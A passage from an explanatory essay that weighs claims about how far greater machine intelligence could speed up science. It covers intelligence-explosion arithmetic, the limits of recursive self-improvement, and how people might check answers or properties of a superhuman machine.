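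These are good reasons to doubt that an isolated genius would achieve much, but weaker reasons to doubt that a better mind could achieve much with the same books, tools and laboratories as everyone else. People also have to invent technology before they can use it. If better minds would invent it sooner, technology's importance is a reason to expect high returns to intelligence over decades, even if the returns over a few weeks are low.

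Amodei thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of the obstacles on his list. For example, a machine might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on live animals. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques. He thinks a larger number of very talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them and because many could have been made years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system that biologists now use to edit genes. They had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way.

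The delay is weaker evidence than it seems. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't show by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007. A cleverer biologist might have guessed this sooner but would still have had to test the guess. Repeated success is also not purely a sign of talent, because one discovery brings money and students that help with the next. A tenfold increase is possible, but Amodei's examples don't establish it.

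Readers have criticised Amodei from both sides. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that his bottlenecks can't be avoided, given that machines might put more intellectual work into a topic than our whole civilisation has. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* points out that people have had creative ideas for reforming American healthcare for decades but lack the political will. Finding a reform that enough people would accept is partly an intellectual problem, but a machine that found one would still have to wait for them to vote for it.

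### Whether the gains compound

In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, designs an even better one. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". If each machine can design a better one, even modest returns to intelligence could matter a great deal.

One gap in this reasoning is that no single person designs an advanced AI system. A machine could be better at designing AI than any individual researcher and still be worse at it than the company that built the machine, which has thousands of employees. Running many copies of the machine would probably make up the difference, if there were enough computers for them.

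The size of each improvement also matters. Chalmers supposes that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to an increase of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would then design a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. If every generation were instead 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 50th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers notes that such figures depend on the scale, since a process that explodes on one measure of intelligence may not explode on another.

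The pace depends on two effects that work against each other. Suppose we can measure a machine's capacity in units that make sense of doubling it, and each doubling makes research s times as fast but the next doubling d times as hard. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and s is 2, the results are:

| Next doubling is harder by a factor of | Second doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
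|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 | 18 months | 113 years |

If the factor is 1.5, the times shrink so quickly that the formula allows infinitely many doublings in four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. In 1996, Yudkowsky described a faster version, in which computers double in speed every two years of their own research time. He assumed that later doublings would be no harder than earlier ones, so the first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months.

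People do much of the research at first, so a better machine speeds it up only a little. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes Bostrom's "crossover" point, after which much of the improvement comes from the AI itself. The value of s should rise as machines take over more of the work, but slow experiments or a shortage of computing power could still keep it low.

Researchers don't know these values well enough to say which row of the table is closest to reality. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses what could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It describes its own numerical estimates as very loose. The greatest uncertainty is how much the discovery of better algorithms would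 speed up as models become more capable, which is a large part of what s represents.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for machines that improve themselves without people. Evidence that AI helps with AI research therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

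Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding computers and agents to a problem leads to more and more repeated and wasted work. That waste would reduce s as the number of agents grew, though better machines might find ways to waste less.

Even a successful intelligence explosion might improve only some abilities. Chalmers distinguishes an ability that improves itself, such as programming, from the abilities people care about. Machines might become enormously better at programming and only slightly better at choosing scientific problems. He thinks this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a machine that is very good at designing AI systems might design one that is good at choosing problems. But the designing machine would need some way to tell when it had succeeded.

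Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine. He explains in a footnote to his essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, that other factors will eventually limit what machines achieve, however intelligent they become. A reader replies that Amodei gives no reason why machines should stop at about the level of the best humans. The two claims are compatible, because machines could go far beyond that level while progress in medicine still depended on how fast patients recover.

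### Checking an answer and understanding it

If a machine above human level produced a theory or a cure, people could sometimes check whether the result was right even if they didn't understand it.

Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers have found that twenty moves are enough to solve it from any starting position, but the shortest solutions come from a gigantic table with little pattern to it. The fastest human solvers take about fifty moves and use methods that fit in a short booklet. Anyone can check one of the computer's solutions by making the moves, though nobody can give a simple reason for each move. The claim that no position needs more than twenty moves is much harder to check, because it covers every position.

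People can even check a claim about something they cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. If he is right every time, she can be practically certain that the balls differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

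In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power and a supply of random numbers can question a far more powerful machine and catch its false answers almost every time. This works for any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take the checker far too long. For example, the checker can test the machine's claim about which player can force a win at the board game Hex, on a board of any size, without knowing how to play well.

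These methods require an exactly stated question, so, like proof checkers, they cannot show that a theory describes the world. Bostrom's examples of problems a quality superintelligence might solve have solutions that are even harder to check, because they have no steps that anyone can verify separately. If a machine produced a new philosophy or a plan for the next century, people might be unable to test it until they had lived with the results.

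People might try to check the machine instead of its answers. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. Fox disputes part of this and concludes that it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a desired trait. Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, engineers might still prove things about a particular machine they designed to be easy to check. But proving that a machine is safe or honest wouldn't show that its theory of physics is true.

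People can use an answer without understanding it. Doctors knew from trials and experience that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for more than seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. That discovery also explained why the drug can damage the stomach and helped chemists find related drugs. Without such an explanation, people may not know when a tested answer will stop working.

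Understanding matters most when tests are scarce. If a machine's theory of quantum gravity predicted something measurable, physicists could check the prediction without understanding the theory. But if the theory and its rivals predicted the same results for every feasible experiment, physicists would have to judge it by how well its parts fit together and how much it explained, which they couldn't do without understanding it. They could ask a second machine to judge the theory, but they would then need a reason to trust that machine.
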